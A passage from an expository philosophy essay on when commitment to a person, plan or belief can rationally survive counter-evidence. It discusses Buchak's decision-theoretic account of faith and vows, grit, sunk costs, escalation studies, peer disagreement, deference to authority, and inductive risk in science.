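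She expects it to be temporary when the claim is true and the evidence comes in fairly regularly. At the start, a person's credence is fragile, and one piece of bad news can make it unwise to go on, even by the standards they had before they heard it. Later their credence is firmer, but bad news can still lower it enough to make them want to leave. Their commitment matters most and is hardest to keep during this middle period. Eventually they have so much favourable evidence that bad news no longer tempts them to leave. If Mary had worked with Andy for another ten years and her credence were 0.99, the same accusation would lower it only to 0.98, and she would keep him even without her commitment.

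But a person in the middle period can't tell whether her doubts are temporary. A student who lacks the ability to finish also gets bad reviews, and she can also tell herself that this is the difficult part. If her claim is false, integrity over time only delays her failure. Buchak acknowledges that commitment makes a false claim harder to abandon.

### What vows do

Even if the earlier Mary has decided to keep Andy, the later Mary may not cooperate. The earlier Mary can influence her by attaching a penalty to leaving. After the accusation, Bob is worth 1.06 more than Andy, so the later Mary will stay if the penalty is more than about 1.06. Buchak thinks this explains why marriages and religious orders begin with public vows that are painful to break. Before taking those vows, the couple date and the future nun goes through a period of discernment, which lets them collect evidence while it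 is still easy to leave.

The cost also determines how much bad news will drive Mary away. With the payoffs in Buchak's example, she leaves when her credence in Andy's innocence falls below the following levels:

| Cost of leaving | Mary leaves if her credence is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.55 |

A cost slightly above 1.06 keeps Mary committed despite this accusation, but lets her leave if she learns anything much worse. A cost of 5 would keep her with a man she thinks almost as likely to be guilty as innocent, which the earlier Mary never wanted. Buchak adds that the cost of breaking a commitment can't make it rational to commit in the first place. It can only help someone carry out a plan she already had good reason to make.

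### Benefits that come only from following through

In the more recent *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, Buchak relies less on risk-avoidance and assumes that people maximise expected utility. She keeps her first two conditions, strong evidence for the claim and inconclusive evidence against it, but changes the third. It now requires that, if the claim is true, committing to it brings benefits that merely taking the risk wouldn't, and that the person has to follow through to get those benefits or to avoid losses from backing out.

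Some of these benefits come from projects that need many steps in a row. Buchak's example is Moses, who has to lead his people out of Egypt while the pharaoh keeps changing his mind about letting them go. If Moses acted on the pharaoh's latest decision, they would never leave. Other benefits depend on other people's plans. In *Faith and Traditions*, Buchak says she can make decisions more easily if her husband is committed to staying in their marriage than if he plans to stay for now.

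In the same paper she treats the decision to commit separately from the decision to follow through, and an example shows why this is necessary. Suppose Mary now maximises expected utility, and the investigators are a little more reliable. The chance of an accusation is still 0.12, but an accusation would lower her credence in Andy's innocence to two-thirds. If commitment brings no benefit, planning to keep him is worth 8 and planning to switch if they accuse him is worth 8.16. But suppose Andy will move his family near the business only if he can count on her, and this is worth an extra 1 to Mary if he is innocent and she sticks with him. Planning to keep him is then worth 8.9, so she should commit.

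If the investigators do accuse Andy, staying is worth (0.67 × 10) − (0.33 × 1) = 6.33 and Bob is worth 7, so Mary will want to leave. Most of the benefit came from the likelier case in which the investigators clear him, and she can no longer count that case in favour of staying. She would stay only if the benefit were more than 2 or leaving carried a penalty of more than 0.67. So even people who are neutral about risk can face this conflict between their earlier and later selves.

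This makes Buchak's third condition quite demanding, since a good reason to become committed may not be a good enough reason to stay committed. Moses must keep going to get his people out, but a woman whose husband has moved cities because of her promise has already had much of the benefit of promising. She may still owe it to him to stay, but that is a moral reason, which Buchak's conditions don't include.

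### When to give up

Buchak thinks it can be rational to give up a commitment if the evidence against the claim is definitive. Suppose Mary finds forged invoices in Andy's handwriting and her credence in his innocence falls to 0.05. Even with the extra benefit of 1, staying with him is now worth −0.45, and she should leave even if she loses 7 by leaving.

Buchak describes this as Mary losing faith in Andy, and denies that her commitment was limited all along. When Mary took Andy on, she didn't intend an exception in case he turned out to be a forger, and she never expected to have to consider it. In the 2017 paper, Buchak adds that a commitment is easier to override when the news is of a kind the person hadn't anticipated, or when it undermines her original reasons for trust.

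Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think unanticipated news is a bigger problem for Buchak's account. Someone starting a doctorate can't foresee all the risks, the opportunities she will have to turn down, or what success will be like, so she can't weigh them all when deciding whether to commit. This is a good reason to reconsider from time to time, though it doesn't show that she should reconsider after every setback. Morton and Paul also object that a runner who never looks at her race times won't know how to improve. Buchak can answer this more easily, because the runner can use her times to plan her training without using them to decide whether to quit.

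### Resolutions and temptation

People also abandon plans when they have learned nothing new. A man resolves to run every morning, wakes up to rain, and decides that a day off would do him good. According to Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*, the philosopher Richard Holton thinks that temptation often works like this, by changing a person's judgement about what is best. Holton's remedy is a resolution, which combines an intention to run with a second intention not to let such changes of mind weaken the first. The runner doesn't reconsider when he sees the rain, because he would probably decide to stay in bed.

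Liberman objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. If the man can decide in his warm bed that he needn't run, he can presumably also decide that he needn't stick to his resolutions today. Keeping a resolution also takes effort. According to *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use, and cites experiments in support. But Morton and Paul note that a replication attempt across many laboratories has cast doubt on the effect.

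Holton's advice suits the runner because the temptation to stay in bed produced his new opinion about days off. It suits Mary less well, since investigators have actually accused Andy. Michael Bratman thinks people should generally not reconsider a plan unless they meet a significant problem with it. He also recommends occasional reconsideration when the stakes are high and a person can deliberate calmly with little trouble. An accusation of fraud is a significant problem, and Mary has time to think about it. A torn hamstring would also give the runner reason to think again, even if it gave him an excuse to stay in bed.

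### Grit

Morton and Paul think the muscle model leaves out a common reason for quitting, which is losing confidence that you will succeed. A student whose papers keep getting rejected by journals may still love her subject and work hard, but gradually conclude that she will never succeed. Grit, the ability to persevere with difficult long-term goals, therefore has to include some resistance to losing confidence. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker that used a spatial reasoning test, on which men usually do better than women. When everyone had to answer every question, so nobody could skip one for lack of confidence, the gap disappeared.

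Morton and Paul think people have *evidential thresholds*, which determine how strong new evidence must be before they change a belief. Like Jackson's permissivist, they think rational people can differ about how much evidence they require. They think a person may have whichever threshold serves her goals best, within the range that epistemic standards allow. One disastrous English paper may be enough to rule out English for a student who hasn't chosen a subject, but once she has committed to physics, she should need much more than one failed exam to conclude that she can't do it.

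She responds to the exam by changing how she studies, and she keeps a record of her setbacks. If enough of them accumulate, she sharply lowers her confidence. Her commitment also doesn't change the significance of evidence she already had. A man who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and never managed it, can't make himself a promising middle-distance runner by resolving to become one.

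This sensibly describes how determined people behave, but it is hard to combine with the usual rule for updating credences. If a student who lacks the ability is twice as likely to fail an exam as one who has it, the rule determines how far a student's credence in her own ability should fall when she fails, and her commitment to physics makes no difference. Commitment has more room to affect her credence if nobody can say exactly how strong one exam is as evidence, which is often true. Morton and Paul favour applying their account to full belief, and only sketch how it would apply to credences.

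Morton and Paul also doubt that grit is good for everyone. A student with money can stay in a course she is struggling with and retake it if she fails. A poorer student who does the same may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to respond to early signs of trouble. People who score highly on measures of grit are more likely to get through initial training at West Point, the American military academy, but Morton and Paul mention a review that questions the size of such effects.

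### Deciding and predicting

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Berislav Marušić (2022) imagines a student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal and a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, with similar odds of success. Only the student's persistence seems reasonable. Marušić thinks Morton and Paul have overlooked the reason, which is that the student's efforts make a decisive difference to whether the journal accepts her paper, whereas the gambler has no influence once his coin is in the slot.

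He also argues that a raised threshold is hard to defend to anyone else. If a careers adviser asked the student why she will succeed where so many have failed, her honest answer, on Morton and Paul's account, would be that she is using a more lenient standard because she has committed herself, and this would not reassure the adviser. And since commitment can't change how she views evidence she already had, their account allows the most grit to people who considered the evidence least before they started.

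Marušić proposes that the student should treat what she will do as something to decide rather than predict. On this view, other people's failures show her how difficult the goal is, and she should consider that when deciding whether and how to pursue it. But they don't settle whether she will keep trying.

Suppose of every hundred students who start a doctorate, sixty finish, twenty-five choose to leave and fifteen fail. An observer who knows only this should give the student a 60% chance of finishing. But she is deciding whether to leave, so it would be odd for her to treat the twenty-five as evidence about her own decision. Of the seventy-five who don't choose to leave, sixty finish, so she can think she has an 80% chance if she continues. This explains much of the difference between her view and the observer's without giving her a more lenient standard. However, some of the twenty-five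 were presumably just as determined when they began, and she would be wise to remember that when planning how to keep going.

Her decision can't change the fact that fifteen failed. Morton and Paul anticipated this difficulty when they discussed Marušić's earlier work. The student often doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough, and each setback is evidence about whether it will. Mary is in a worse position. She can decide whether to stay with Andy, but she has no more control over whether he committed fraud than the gambler has over the slot machine. A marriage falls between these cases, because each spouse has only partial control over whether it lasts.

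### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and can't recover. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, because they are the same whatever one does next. By this standard, a student seems to reason badly if she says she can't leave now because she has already spent four years on her degree.

She may have a better reason than she gives. Suppose she values the degree at 20 and each year of study at −2. At the start of a five-year programme, the years ahead total −10, so she needs a credence above 0.5 that she will finish. With one year left, the total is −2, and a credence above 0.1 is enough. She can therefore be much less confident than when she started and still have good reason to continue. Her four years matter because they have brought her close to the end, and someone who had reached the same point without them would have the same reason to continue.

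Mary's reasons are not sunk costs either, since the harm of breaking a vow and the benefits of keeping one both lie in the future. But Buchak suggests that commitments may become more valuable the longer they last, which would give people reason to endure stronger counter-evidence over time. She cites Thomas Kelly's argument that it can be rational to honour sunk costs, because carrying on can ensure that past efforts were not in vain. A woman who completes her late father's unfinished book, for example, may reasonably care that his work came to something. But carrying on redeems past efforts only if it succeeds, and wanting to redeem them is no reason to expect success. That desire also grows with every wasted year, so people who gave it much weight could find it hardest to leave their worst projects.

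### Do people persist too long?

Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half of them first chose a division to fund, and the rest learned that another executive had chosen one. Each student then learned whether that division had done well or badly, and divided $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the previously funded division between $8 million and $10 million.

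Giving a failing division more money isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may need more. But students who read about the same failure and weren't responsible for it gave much less than those who were, and responsibility shouldn't affect what the division needs. The students were spending imaginary money, though, and had made no promises to anyone.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the sunk cost effect with real money. They randomly charged sixty people buying theatre season tickets either the full $15 or a reduced price. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while those with discounts went to 3.3. In the second half, there was no significant difference. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Daniel Friedman and colleagues found only a small and erratic effect in a computer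 game about digging for treasure. So people sometimes honour sunk costs, but not reliably, and the effect may fade.

The economist Steven Levitt studied larger decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website where people who couldn't decide on a change, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. More than 20,000 people tossed the coin, and Levitt surveyed them after two and six months. People who got heads were about 25% more likely to report making the change. For important decisions, they were also happier after six months than people who got tails.

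Happier people might be more willing to change their lives, so simply comparing those who changed with those who didn't could be misleading. The random coin toss helps because people who got heads and people who got tails should have been alike beforehand. But many people ignored the coin, so the result mainly applies to those it could sway. Many also didn't answer the later surveys, and people who were pleased with a change may have been more likely to reply. As a check, Levitt asked participants' friends and relatives for their views, and their answers broadly supported the result.

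Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. That gives someone who is truly torn about leaving a job a reason to lean towards leaving. It is weaker evidence against Buchak, because the commitments she describes begin with high confidence, and people who consult a coin have usually lost that confidence. Six months is also a short time in which to judge a marriage or a career. Some of the changes people considered, such as starting a business, meant making a new commitment rather than breaking an old one.

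### Steadfast or stubborn?

The New Rambler's *There's Grit, and Then There's True Grit* points out that nobody can follow the rule "never give up, except when giving up is best." A person needs some other way to tell whether she is being steadfast or stubborn.

On Buchak's account, Mary should admit that Andy is less likely to be innocent than she used to think. If she instead finds a reason to dismiss each new accusation, and her credence is still 0.9 after five of them, that is one sign that she is protecting her opinion of him and not just her commitment. Staw's experiment gives her a reason to ask someone who didn't make the original decision how strong the evidence is. That person may not be the best judge of whether Mary should *stay*, because he hasn't promised Andy anything, but he has less reason to explain the accusations away.

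She can also decide in advance what would make her leave. Return to the student with ten reviews, and suppose that each has a 0.1 chance of going badly if she has the ability to finish, but a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. If the results of the reviews are independent, three possible rules would work out as follows:

| Rule | Chance that an able student leaves | Chance that an unable student leaves |
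|---|---|---|
| Leave after the first bad review | 65% | 99.9% |
| Leave after the fourth bad review | 1% | 83% |
| Never leave | 0% | 0% |

The second rule protects able students almost as well as refusing to leave would, and most unable students still leave. But they spend much longer on the degree first, and the rule would be less reliable if the same hostile examiner conducted every review.

In principle, the student could do at least as well by updating her credence after each review and working out whether to continue. But with a rule, she decides what counts as a bad review before she has one to explain away. Itamar Simonson and Staw found some support for this in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), a laboratory study in which people invested less in a losing product if they had first set a minimum target for it. A rule can also help her persevere, because she doesn't have to reopen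 the question after two bad reviews.

A stopping rule is less suitable for a marriage. If a husband announced at the wedding that he would leave after the fourth serious quarrel, he would lose much of the benefit of committing himself, since his wife couldn't count on him after the third. He would lose much less by saying he would leave if she were ever violent. That condition would apply only when he had good reason to leave, and she could still rely on him through any number of quarrels.

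## Can a belief rationally be held firm against counter-evidence?

After the investigators accuse Andy of fraud, Mary may still have good reason to keep him as her partner. Whether she should go on *believing* that he is innocent is a separate question. Suppose she would need a credence of 0.85 to form that belief for the first time, and her credence has fallen to 0.83. An evidentialist would tell her to stop believing it. Buchak argues in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement* (2021) that a person in this position may sometimes keep her belief, provided she lowers her credence as the evidence requires.

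### Believing as a risk

Buchak adapts a model from the philosopher Isaac Levi that treats believing a claim as a gamble on its truth. A true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0. Agnosticism is worth M whether the claim is true or false, where M is at least 0.5 but less than 1.

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe X | 1 | 0 |
| Be agnostic | M | M |
| Believe not-X | 0 | 1 |

If a person's credence in X is *p*, believing X has an expected utility of (*p* × 1) + ((1 − *p*) × 0) = *p*. Agnosticism has a utility of M whether or not X is true. So she should believe X if her credence is above M, believe not-X if it is below 1 − M, and otherwise be agnostic.

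M has the same role as the threshold in James's argument from two aims, so a person whose M is 0.8 treats a false belief as four times as bad as a true belief is good. An earlier example of Buchak's, about belief in God, uses different utilities but also requires a credence of 0.8.

Buchak uses the model to evaluate beliefs, whether people choose them or form or keep them automatically. If people tend to hang on to important beliefs without meaning to, we can still use the model to assess whether that tendency serves them well.

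### Committing before and after the bad news

Helen is a moral philosopher who believes consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Her credence in it is 0.9 and her M is 0.8. She is about to discuss it with a colleague whose judgement she thinks is as good as her own. There is a 0.2 chance that he rejects the theory, and learning this would lower her credence to 0.7. She can plan to become agnostic if he disagrees, or commit to believing the theory whatever he says.

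| | True, he agrees | True, he disagrees | False, he agrees | False, he disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's credence | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Commit to believing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Revise if he disagrees | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Committing is worth 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.9, and planning to revise is worth 0.76 + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.92, so she should plan to revise. Good's theorem implies the same for beliefs as for acts, since the conversation itself has no downside for her.

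Now suppose that steadfast belief brings an extra benefit, *b*, if consequentialism is true, and nothing if it is false. Committing is then worth 0.9 × (1 + *b*), which is more than 0.92 if *b* is above about 0.02. But if her colleague does disagree, keeping the belief is worth 0.7 × (1 + *b*) and agnosticism is worth 0.8, so she should keep the belief only if *b* is above about 0.14.

The second figure is more than six times the first, for the same reason that Mary could do well to commit herself to Andy and still want to leave after an accusation. Before the conversation, Helen has a 0.9 chance of getting the benefit and only a 0.2 chance of having to keep a belief that, without the benefit, is worth 0.1 less than agnosticism. After her colleague disagrees, she faces the full loss of 0.1 and has only a 0.7 chance of getting the benefit.

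If *b* is 0.1, Helen has reason to commit herself but will want to back out when she hears the bad news. As with a vow, the prospect of a loss from backing out can hold her to her plan. A loss of just over 0.03 would be enough here, and having to rethink everything she had worked out on the assumption that consequentialism was true might be that large a loss.

Buchak calls a belief that someone is committed to keeping despite some counter-evidence a *conviction*. She distinguishes this from a kind of dogmatism that philosophers associate with Saul Kripke, in which a person who takes a claim to be true infers that any evidence against it must be misleading, and ignores it. Helen, by contrast, lowers her credence to 0.7 because her colleague disagrees, and she would have to give up the belief if her credence fell much further.

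### What steadfast belief is good for

Some of the benefits Buchak has in mind come from never wavering. It may be better always to believe that a trustworthy friend is trustworthy than to believe it some days and doubt it on others. Steadfast belief can also help with long projects, for the same reasons that steadfast action can.

She calls another benefit "confident evaluation". While Helen is committed to consequentialism, she can spend her time working out how to do the most good, and needn't keep up with the literature on Kant or the virtues. If the theory is true, Helen will learn more this way than by constantly re-examining its foundations.

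Buchak has no precise way of measuring these benefits, but suggests comparing them with the advantage of a true belief over agnosticism. For Helen that advantage is 0.2, so a benefit of 0.14 would have to matter to her about 70% as much. If her credence had fallen to 0.5, the benefit would have to be more than 0.6, three times that advantage, which is a lot to expect from saving some reading time.

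The benefit must also depend partly on the work Helen has already put in. Suppose *b* is 0.2, so that keeping her belief at a credence of 0.7 is worth 0.84, and that a student with no opinion about consequentialism reaches the same credence. If he could get the same benefit by committing himself today, he should do so, and it would no longer be true that Helen may keep her belief while others with the same evidence shouldn't adopt it. Her years of work can explain this difference, because he would need years to catch up. The difference would be harder to explain if the benefit were immediate.

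### When equals disagree

Helen's conversation is an example of peer disagreement, in which people with similar abilities and equally good evidence reach different conclusions. Buchak starts from three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: peers often disagree about morality, politics and religion; learning that a peer disagrees should change one's opinion considerably; and people ought to keep their opinions on these subjects.

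Some philosophers reject the first claim because they doubt that people who disagree with them about such important matters are their peers. Others reject the second, perhaps because they think they have an insight they can't communicate. Still others accept that they must give up many of their opinions. Buchak can keep a version of all three claims because she takes the second to be about credence and the third to be about belief.

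Her account doesn't justify holding every belief firm against counter-evidence. In an example from David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither has any long-term interest in having been right, so both should lower their credences and stop believing their own answers. Helen might also have to give up consequentialism if she met many peers who had independently rejected it.

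The order in which people get their evidence can therefore affect what they should believe. A consequentialist and an opponent might share everything they know, agree on a credence of 0.5, and each keep the belief they started with if their commitments were valuable enough. Richard Feldman denies that rational belief has such a "law of inertia". Buchak thinks it does for convictions, though not for credences. She admits that holding a belief one wouldn't adopt afresh would be uncomfortable, but counts this in favour of her view, because thoughtful people feel uncomfortable when someone they respect disagrees with them. They would have no reason to feel this way if they thought their opponent was simply less able.

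But Helen probably knew that philosophers disagreed about consequentialism before she formed a view. If so, her credence may never have been as high as 0.9 on all her evidence. Buchak suggests that a person can first assess the evidence apart from other people's opinions, see whether it would be rational to commit on that basis, and then add those opinions as counter-evidence. This is unconvincing, because a juror who has heard both sides can't commit herself to a guilty verdict on the prosecution's evidence and then treat the defence's evidence as later counter-evidence. The account works better for someone who is surprised to find that her peers disagree, but few people who hold views about religion or politics are surprised by this.

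### Traditions

Buchak also uses convictions to explain why people remain loyal to scientific, moral and religious traditions, whose members share core assumptions that they seldom justify. In one of her examples, second-century astronomers who followed Ptolemy assumed that the earth was at the centre of the universe and that systems of spheres moved the planets. When the observed positions of the planets seemed to contradict this, geocentrists kept the assumption and made the theory more complex. Astronomers eventually replaced the theory with ones in which the earth and the other planets orbit the sun.

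She calls the geocentrists' resistance *recalcitrance* and thinks it can be rational. A tradition contains the work of many thoughtful people, so an astronomer who knows of no serious rival may reasonably start with a credence of 0.9. An anomaly lowers it only to 0.7, because he may still find an explanation. If his M is 0.8 and a steadfast true belief is worth an extra 0.2 to him, he should keep believing as long as his credence is above 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67.

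People in different traditions also tend to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A common explanation, going back to Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, is that they have different concepts and so don't fully understand one another. Buchak thinks this explanation is unnecessary. In her model, a geocentrist and a heliocentrist could pool their evidence, agree that each theory was 0.5 likely, and still keep their own convictions. This explains how their beliefs can differ when they agree about how strong the evidence is. In real disputes people usually disagree about that too, and her model doesn't explain why.

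Her account is better at explaining *conversion*, the experience of breaking suddenly with a tradition. A long series of small anomalies may lower the astronomer's credence from 0.9 to 0.66, while his belief survives all but the last. When he gives it up, he can see that without his commitment he would have stopped believing at 0.8, so it will seem to him that he has long had reason to leave the tradition.

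At a credence of 0.66, though, he should become agnostic. He has little reason yet to believe that the earth goes round the sun, since his credence in that is at most 0.34. He would move directly from one belief to the other only if giving up his current belief were so bad for him that he kept it until the evidence strongly favoured the rival theory, or if a great deal of evidence arrived at once. Buchak suggests that Saint Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus was a case of much evidence arriving at once.

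### Deferring to an authority

The counter-evidence may also be a person's own reasoning. In one of Buchak's examples, a physics student gets an answer that differs from his professor's and can't find her mistake. He should probably still accept her answer, because novices are bad at noticing their own errors.

Holding a belief against counter-evidence often requires no special commitment. If the student's credence in the professor's answer is still 0.95 after he has done the problem himself, he should believe it on any view. Buchak calls his faith in the professor "inert" in such cases. His faith makes a difference only if his own reasoning lowers his credence below M, the level he would otherwise need for belief, for example to 0.7 when M is 0.8. Buchak thinks he may still do well to believe the professor, because he will then look for his own mistake and use her result in other problems,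 and people often become experts by learning in this way.

The same applies to advice. Suppose a man has quarrelled with a friend, and someone who knows them both tells him to apologise. He thinks it over and concludes that he did nothing wrong. He has reason to distrust that conclusion because it suits him. Buchak recommends having an adviser to defer to in matters like this. But if he gives his own reasoning as little weight as it deserves, his credence may already favour apologising.

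Religious authorities are a harder case, because people don't agree on who the experts are, and a believer often judges her tradition's authorities by standards she learned from them. Buchak replies that a child whose parents and teachers have been reliable about other things can reasonably trust the authorities they trust. The child can later lose faith in those authorities if the evidence against them becomes strong enough. Buchak says the same about quacks, and about Jennifer Lackey's worry that experts could exploit people who defer to them. A person who defers to an expert should still keep track of how likely the expert is to be right.

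### Is this just convenient?

Helen's conviction makes her more likely to be wrong. She has a 0.1 chance of ending up with a false belief if she commits herself, compared with 0.04 if she plans to revise. A critic could say that she is giving up some accuracy for a more convenient intellectual life.

Buchak partly answers this objection by counting only the benefits that a person gets if her belief is true. This condition rules out wishful thinking. A man who believes in his wife's fidelity because doubt makes him miserable avoids that misery whether or not she is faithful. It also rules out the billionaire who pays a woman to believe that the number of stars is even. But he could offer to pay only if the number is even, and Pascal's heaven is likewise a reward for a true belief. Buchak adds that the benefits must come from representing the world correctly, which seems to exclude the billionaire's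 revised offer. Unlike Pascal, she also requires good evidence at the start.

Even so, some of the benefits Buchak describes look practical. If Catholicism is true, a nun may live a better life by never leaving her convent, but this doesn't show her belief is justified as an attempt to get at the truth. Buchak offers to rely only on confident evaluation, which she considers an epistemic benefit. Helen's conviction may indeed help her discover other truths.

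But Helen could get much the same benefit by *accepting* consequentialism. She could use it as a premise in her research and ignore rival theories during working hours while remaining agnostic about whether it is true. Will Fleisher uses a model similar to Buchak's to defend scientists who stay committed to a theory, but he defends endorsement, which he distinguishes from belief. None of Buchak's conditions shows that Helen needs to believe the theory rather than just accept it. One could reply that belief keeps people going with less effort, which fits Soter's account of how tiring acceptance can be, but saving effort is a practical benefit. The case for belief is stronger in friendship, where someone may want her friend to believe her and not merely act as if he did.

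### Conspiracy theorists and closed schools

Suppose a man believes that the moon landings were faked. He admits that the rocks and photographs count somewhat against this, but says that he organises much of his thinking around the theory and is committed to it. Buchak's first condition for rational faith excludes most people like him, because it requires high initial confidence and she holds that credences must fit the evidence. She notes that if credences only had to be consistent with one another, rational faith would be "fairly easy to come by".

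The condition that counter-evidence be inconclusive helps less. The man can say that anyone who faked the moon landings would also have faked the rocks. If his credences allow for this, the rocks are inconclusive for him, and a more elaborate conspiracy could explain away almost anything else. To criticise him, we have to say that those credences are unreasonable, which is a judgement about his evidence, not about commitment.

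Someone who began reasonably is more of a problem for Buchak. Suppose a student's teachers at an institute all accept a certain theory of the mind. They are able and honest, and what they have taught her justifies her credence of 0.9 in the theory. She commits to it and stops reading its critics. Buchak counts ignoring such sources among the benefits of a conviction, but also relies on the believer's credence to determine when to give the conviction up. If the student never hears the objections, they can't change her credence.

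Suppose the critics have five independent objections, each twice as likely to arise if the theory is false as if it is true. Together they would lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.22. If she hears only one, it falls to 0.82, which is high enough for her to believe the theory even without a commitment. She has updated correctly on everything she has heard, and by her own estimate she meets all three of Buchak's conditions.

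None of those conditions requires the student to find out what the critics think. Clifford's duty of inquiry would, and Buchak could add a similar duty and keep the rest of her account. Reading the critics would take some of the time the student's conviction was meant to save, but she could do it one afternoon a week and spend the others working on the theory.

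## How much evidence is enough when other people bear the risk?

The student who never reads her theory's critics is mostly risking her own accuracy. If she becomes a therapist and treats people according to the theory, her patients bear the risk too. Buchak's defence of commitment doesn't automatically extend to them, because Buchak's calculations use only the decision-maker's own gains, losses and attitude to risk.

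Suppose Mary starts her business with her brother's savings, so the payoffs are his. With her usual risk function, r(p) = p², she still slightly prefers Andy (7.1) to Bob (7). Her brother has the same credence of 0.9 in Andy's innocence but is more cautious, with r(p) = p³. For him, Andy is worth −1 + (0.9³ × 10) = 6.29, so he would choose Bob. Mary's choice is rational by her own standards, but her brother's money is at risk. If she also enjoys working with Andy, she has a reason to take the risk that doesn't benefit her brother. James defended believing only when the risk is one's own, and Mary's right to commit herself seems to have the same limit.

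### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that because of it, scientists can't keep ethics out of their work:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
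4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares two hypotheses from quality control, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We should want much more confidence about the drug. He also wonders how probable the Manhattan Project scientists thought it had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

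Expected utility gives a simple rule for how much confidence is enough. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain of G if it is true and a loss of L if it is false, compared with not acting. If the credence is *p*, acting is better when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

*p* × G > (1 − *p*) × L, which is the same as *p* > L / (L + G)

If the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is ten times the gain, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. Under the same rule, Mary's threshold would be 0.8 if she maximised expected utility, since she stands to lose four times as much as she could gain. A risk-avoidant person needs r(*p*), not *p*, to exceed L / (L + G), so her thresholds are higher.

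| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Threshold, expected utility | Threshold, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 times | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The credence the rule requires depends heavily on whose losses we count. Suppose a company makes 1 by selling a safe batch of a drug that patients could get just as easily elsewhere. If the batch is toxic, the company pays a fine of 1 and the patients lose 1,000. If the company counts only its own losses, it should sell once its credence that the batch is safe is above 0.5. If it also counts the patients' losses, it needs a credence above 1,001 / 1,002, or about 0.999. Clifford's shipowner was insured, so he had the same reason to settle for too little evidence.

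Even the second figure may be too low. Under the rule, a company with a credence of 0.9995 should sell, although the patients get nothing in return for the remaining risk. The rule adds everyone's gains and losses together, so its result doesn't depend on who gains and who loses.

### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, draws the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad an error would be, Jeffrey thinks scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

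His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a vet has the same question about a pet monkey. The batch might be safe enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist just accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe, she will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Using the strictest standard for both doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the monkey. If she tells them both that the probability is, say, 0.98, each can apply a suitable threshold.

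Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, so she still has to judge whether her evidence is strong enough to accept that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that she needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can have a credence without first deciding to accept a claim about it. But Jeffrey admits that his view has serious difficulties, including that it doesn't resemble science as we know it. For example, textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

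Heather Douglas gives a better answer to Jeffrey in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a final probability, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her best-known example concerns studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. A pathologist examining a slide of rat liver must decide whether a borderline growth is a tumour. If she counts the doubtful cases, she is more likely to exaggerate the danger of dioxin, and if she leaves them out, she is more likely to miss it. Her choice affects any probability she later reports.

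She could in principle report a probability for every slide, as Jeffrey might suggest, but she has also chosen the strain of rat, the doses and the statistical model, and nobody could use a report that left all of these choices open. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that government advisers also have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of how they must communicate their results. For instance, if an official form offers only "likely" and "very likely", an adviser whose credence is near the boundary has to consider which mistake would be worse.

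Douglas holds that values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but mustn't take the place of evidence. A pathologist may count doubtful growths as tumours because missing a carcinogen would be terrible, but wanting the government to ban dioxin doesn't entitle her to report a tumour on a healthy liver. This is close to the view that Hannah needs more evidence about the bank when a large bill is due. An evidentialist about credences can also accept Douglas's view, as long as the pathologist's own confidence about each slide fits what she sees.

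### Whose attitude to risk?

Mary and her brother disagree about the risk even when they agree on the probabilities and the payoffs. He can tell her what he would prefer, but the person deciding often doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk.

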